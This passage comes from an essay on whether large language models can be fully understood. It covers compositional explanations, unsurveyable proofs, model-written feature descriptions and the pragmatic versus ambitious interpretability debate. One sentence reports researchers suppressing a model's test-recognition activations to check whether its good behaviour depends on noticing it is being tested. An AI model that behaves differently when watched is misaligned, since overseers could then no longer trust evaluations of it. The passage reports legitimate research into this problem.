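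Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that the principle is true, and invite others to prove or refute it. They compare it to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can likewise understand any other in its class. But simulating something is different from understanding it. A person with enough paper and many thousands of years could work out a language model's next token by hand and might still have no idea why that token rhymed. Nobody has defined a class of minds that share an ability to understand, and the comparison would help only if someone could.

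### Explanations made of parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a way to search for understandable explanations without assuming that they exist. They start by splitting the cost of describing a model's behaviour into two parts:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

Here $L$ is a length in bits, and the last term is the length of the corrections needed to get from what the explanation predicts to what the model actually does. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections, while an exact one needs none. The researchers don't require exactness, and look for the shortest explanation whose error is within a set limit.

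They also require the explanation to be compositional. People must be able to describe each part separately, and the descriptions, together with the connections between the parts, must account for the whole. Each description must be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part does. This rules out empty descriptions such as "this part is a mathematical function", which is true of every part.

The parts that people need may differ from the network's neurons or layers, so the researchers look for a compressive refinement, which reorganises the model into simpler parts without changing what it does. Their example is a model that recognises animals and their colours, with the mechanisms for the two tasks tangled together. Suppose there are 20 animals and 10 colours. A description that treats every combination separately has 200 cases. If someone can separate the two mechanisms, 20 descriptions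 of animals and 10 of colours are enough.

Splitting a model into ever smaller parts doesn't always help, because the diagram of connections between them can become too large to follow. Simpler parts can also be harder to relate to anything people know. Gauderis and colleagues account for this second problem with their parsimony criterion, under which a refinement improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the parts and connections as it adds in interpreting them. If a new arrangement saves 500 bits but its parts take 700 more bits to put into human terms, the old arrangement was better.

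Nobody knows how to measure how hard it is to put something into human terms. The researchers instead choose a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find easier, such as those with few connections. If the code ranks structures correctly, every compressive refinement satisfies the criterion. But whether the code ranks them correctly is the question that explanatory optimism was supposed to answer. The researchers acknowledge this, and suggest that if the optimism is wrong for some model, the search for a simpler arrangement will fail. A search might also fail because someone did it badly.

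They also cite a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into steps that each involve only a few variables, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. There could still be billions of steps. A language model is already a long list of multiplications and additions, each involving two numbers, and people are unable to understand that list.

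Even so, because the requirement is that people can understand each part separately, the argument from size has to show more than that the whole explanation would be long. A compositional explanation of a language model might fill a library, but someone who wanted to know how the model rhymes would need to read only the part about rhyme, provided that the mechanisms described elsewhere had little effect on it.

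### Understanding more than one mind can hold

People already rely on knowledge that nobody can hold in mind all at once. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their proof works roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions.
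2. This map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 particular arrangements of regions.
3. For each of these arrangements, there is a way to colour the map with four colours after all, starting from a colouring of a smaller map. So no map needs five colours.

A mathematician can follow this plan, but checking all the arrangements took more than a thousand hours of computer time. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof was unsurveyable, meaning that no person could check all of it by reading. He thought mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on an experiment, since they had to trust that the computer worked properly.

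There are good reasons for that trust. Other mathematicians later found a simpler version with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof in which a small, well-tested program checked every step. A proof that people can read isn't always safer. Alfred Kempe published a short proof of the theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake.

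Mathematicians clearly understand why the method works and have good evidence that every case passes. They don't have a single explanation, covering all the cases, of why four colours are enough, and some still hope to find one. A compact proof about a neural network would leave people in a similar position, understanding the general argument but relying on a computer to check the parameters.

Understanding can also be spread over many people. The classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a branch of algebra, took about a hundred mathematicians and more than 10,000 pages. Probably no one has ever had all the details in mind. Mathematicians can use each other's results without knowing the proofs because the statement of a theorem includes exactly what is assumed and what is proved. The system isn't perfect. Experts announced the classification as complete in the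 early 1980s, but part of it had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with a proof of over 1,000 pages.

A community could study a language model in the same way if the model had parts with equally clear boundaries. Anthropic found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. If a person needed ten minutes to understand each one, the whole list would take about 2,500 working years, which 250 people could finish in a decade. The harder problem is that features don't come with statements of the conditions they depend on and what they reliably do when those conditions hold. Someone who relied on a colleague's description of a rhyme feature couldn't be sure that the feature behaved the same way in a limerick, and nobody could be sure that the 30 million features left nothing out.

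So people can understand something too large for any one of them to hold in mind. But in the cases where they do, someone has organised the material so that each person can rely on the parts they haven't read. Training doesn't organise a network this way, so researchers would have to.

### Descriptions written by other models

Researchers can save those 2,500 years by having a language model write the descriptions. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. For each neuron, GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the texts that activated it had in common. OpenAI tested each description by having a model use it to predict how active the neuron would be in other texts. Most descriptions scored poorly, and only slightly more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect prediction.

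In the later paper *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The trained models could sometimes report information that the other model had learned through extra training and that did not appear in its input text.

Whether readers of such answers understand anything depends on what they can do with them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to the words of an oracle. People can have good reasons to believe an oracle, such as its past record, but those reasons are unrelated to the content of its answers. A model that answers "it is planning to rhyme with 'day'" is like an oracle until someone checks the answer.

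A description of a single feature is easy to check. If a model describes a feature as active on words that rhyme with "day", a person can try "weigh" and "bouquet", then suppress the feature and see whether the rhymes disappear. If the description passes these tests, the person understands the feature as well as if they had written the description themselves.

Nobody could check 30 million descriptions this way, so people would have to test a sample. If they picked 1,000 at random and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the descriptions were wrong. But almost 90,000 could still be wrong, and they would not know which ones. For most features, they would be trusting the model that wrote the descriptions because the sample had no mistakes.

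Answers to questions about activations are even harder to check, because a plausible answer may be a guess. Activations contain a lot of information about the text, so a model could infer from them that the text is a poem about bees and suggest "clover" without detecting any plan to write it. These answers therefore need the same checks as the reasons Claude itself gives for writing "clover".

### Whether to aim for complete understanding

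Researchers disagree about how much of this difficulty they need to overcome. In "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability", published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had become less hopeful about reverse-engineering networks almost completely, and had turned to problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. They recommend measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying simple methods first, even if those methods reveal little about the mechanism. One of their examples comes from Anthropic, where researchers suppressed activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, to see whether the model would still behave well when it was less likely to notice one. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises tests.

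A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older aim in "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability", arguing that researchers should still try to understand fully how networks work. One of his reasons is that two explanations can predict the same behaviour in every available test but different behaviour later, so researchers could tell them apart only by looking at the mechanism. He compares gaining this understanding to switching from printing out a few values to using a proper debugger. He also thinks the field is making measurable progress, because researchers are finding smaller circuits that match the network's behaviour more closely. His main example is the models with mostly zero weights that he helped develop.

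The argument from size is mainly a problem for Gao's programme. If no short explanation of a capable model exists, Nanda's approach is mostly unaffected, because it only requires explanations that are good enough for a particular task. Gao's requires a model with parts that people can understand separately, and so far the sparse models that seem to have such parts are small and take far more compute to train than ordinary ones. Like Gao, Gauderis and colleagues look for explanations that are as complete as possible, but they have set out a theory and not yet applied it to a large language model.

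The pragmatic programme has a different weakness. Interventions that work give researchers little basis for predicting what happens in situations they have not tested, as Jonas and Kording's microprocessor illustrates. For the bee poem, a pragmatic researcher might be satisfied with a steering vector that makes Claude's hexameters scan more reliably, but Gao would still want to know how the model keeps track of the twelve syllables.
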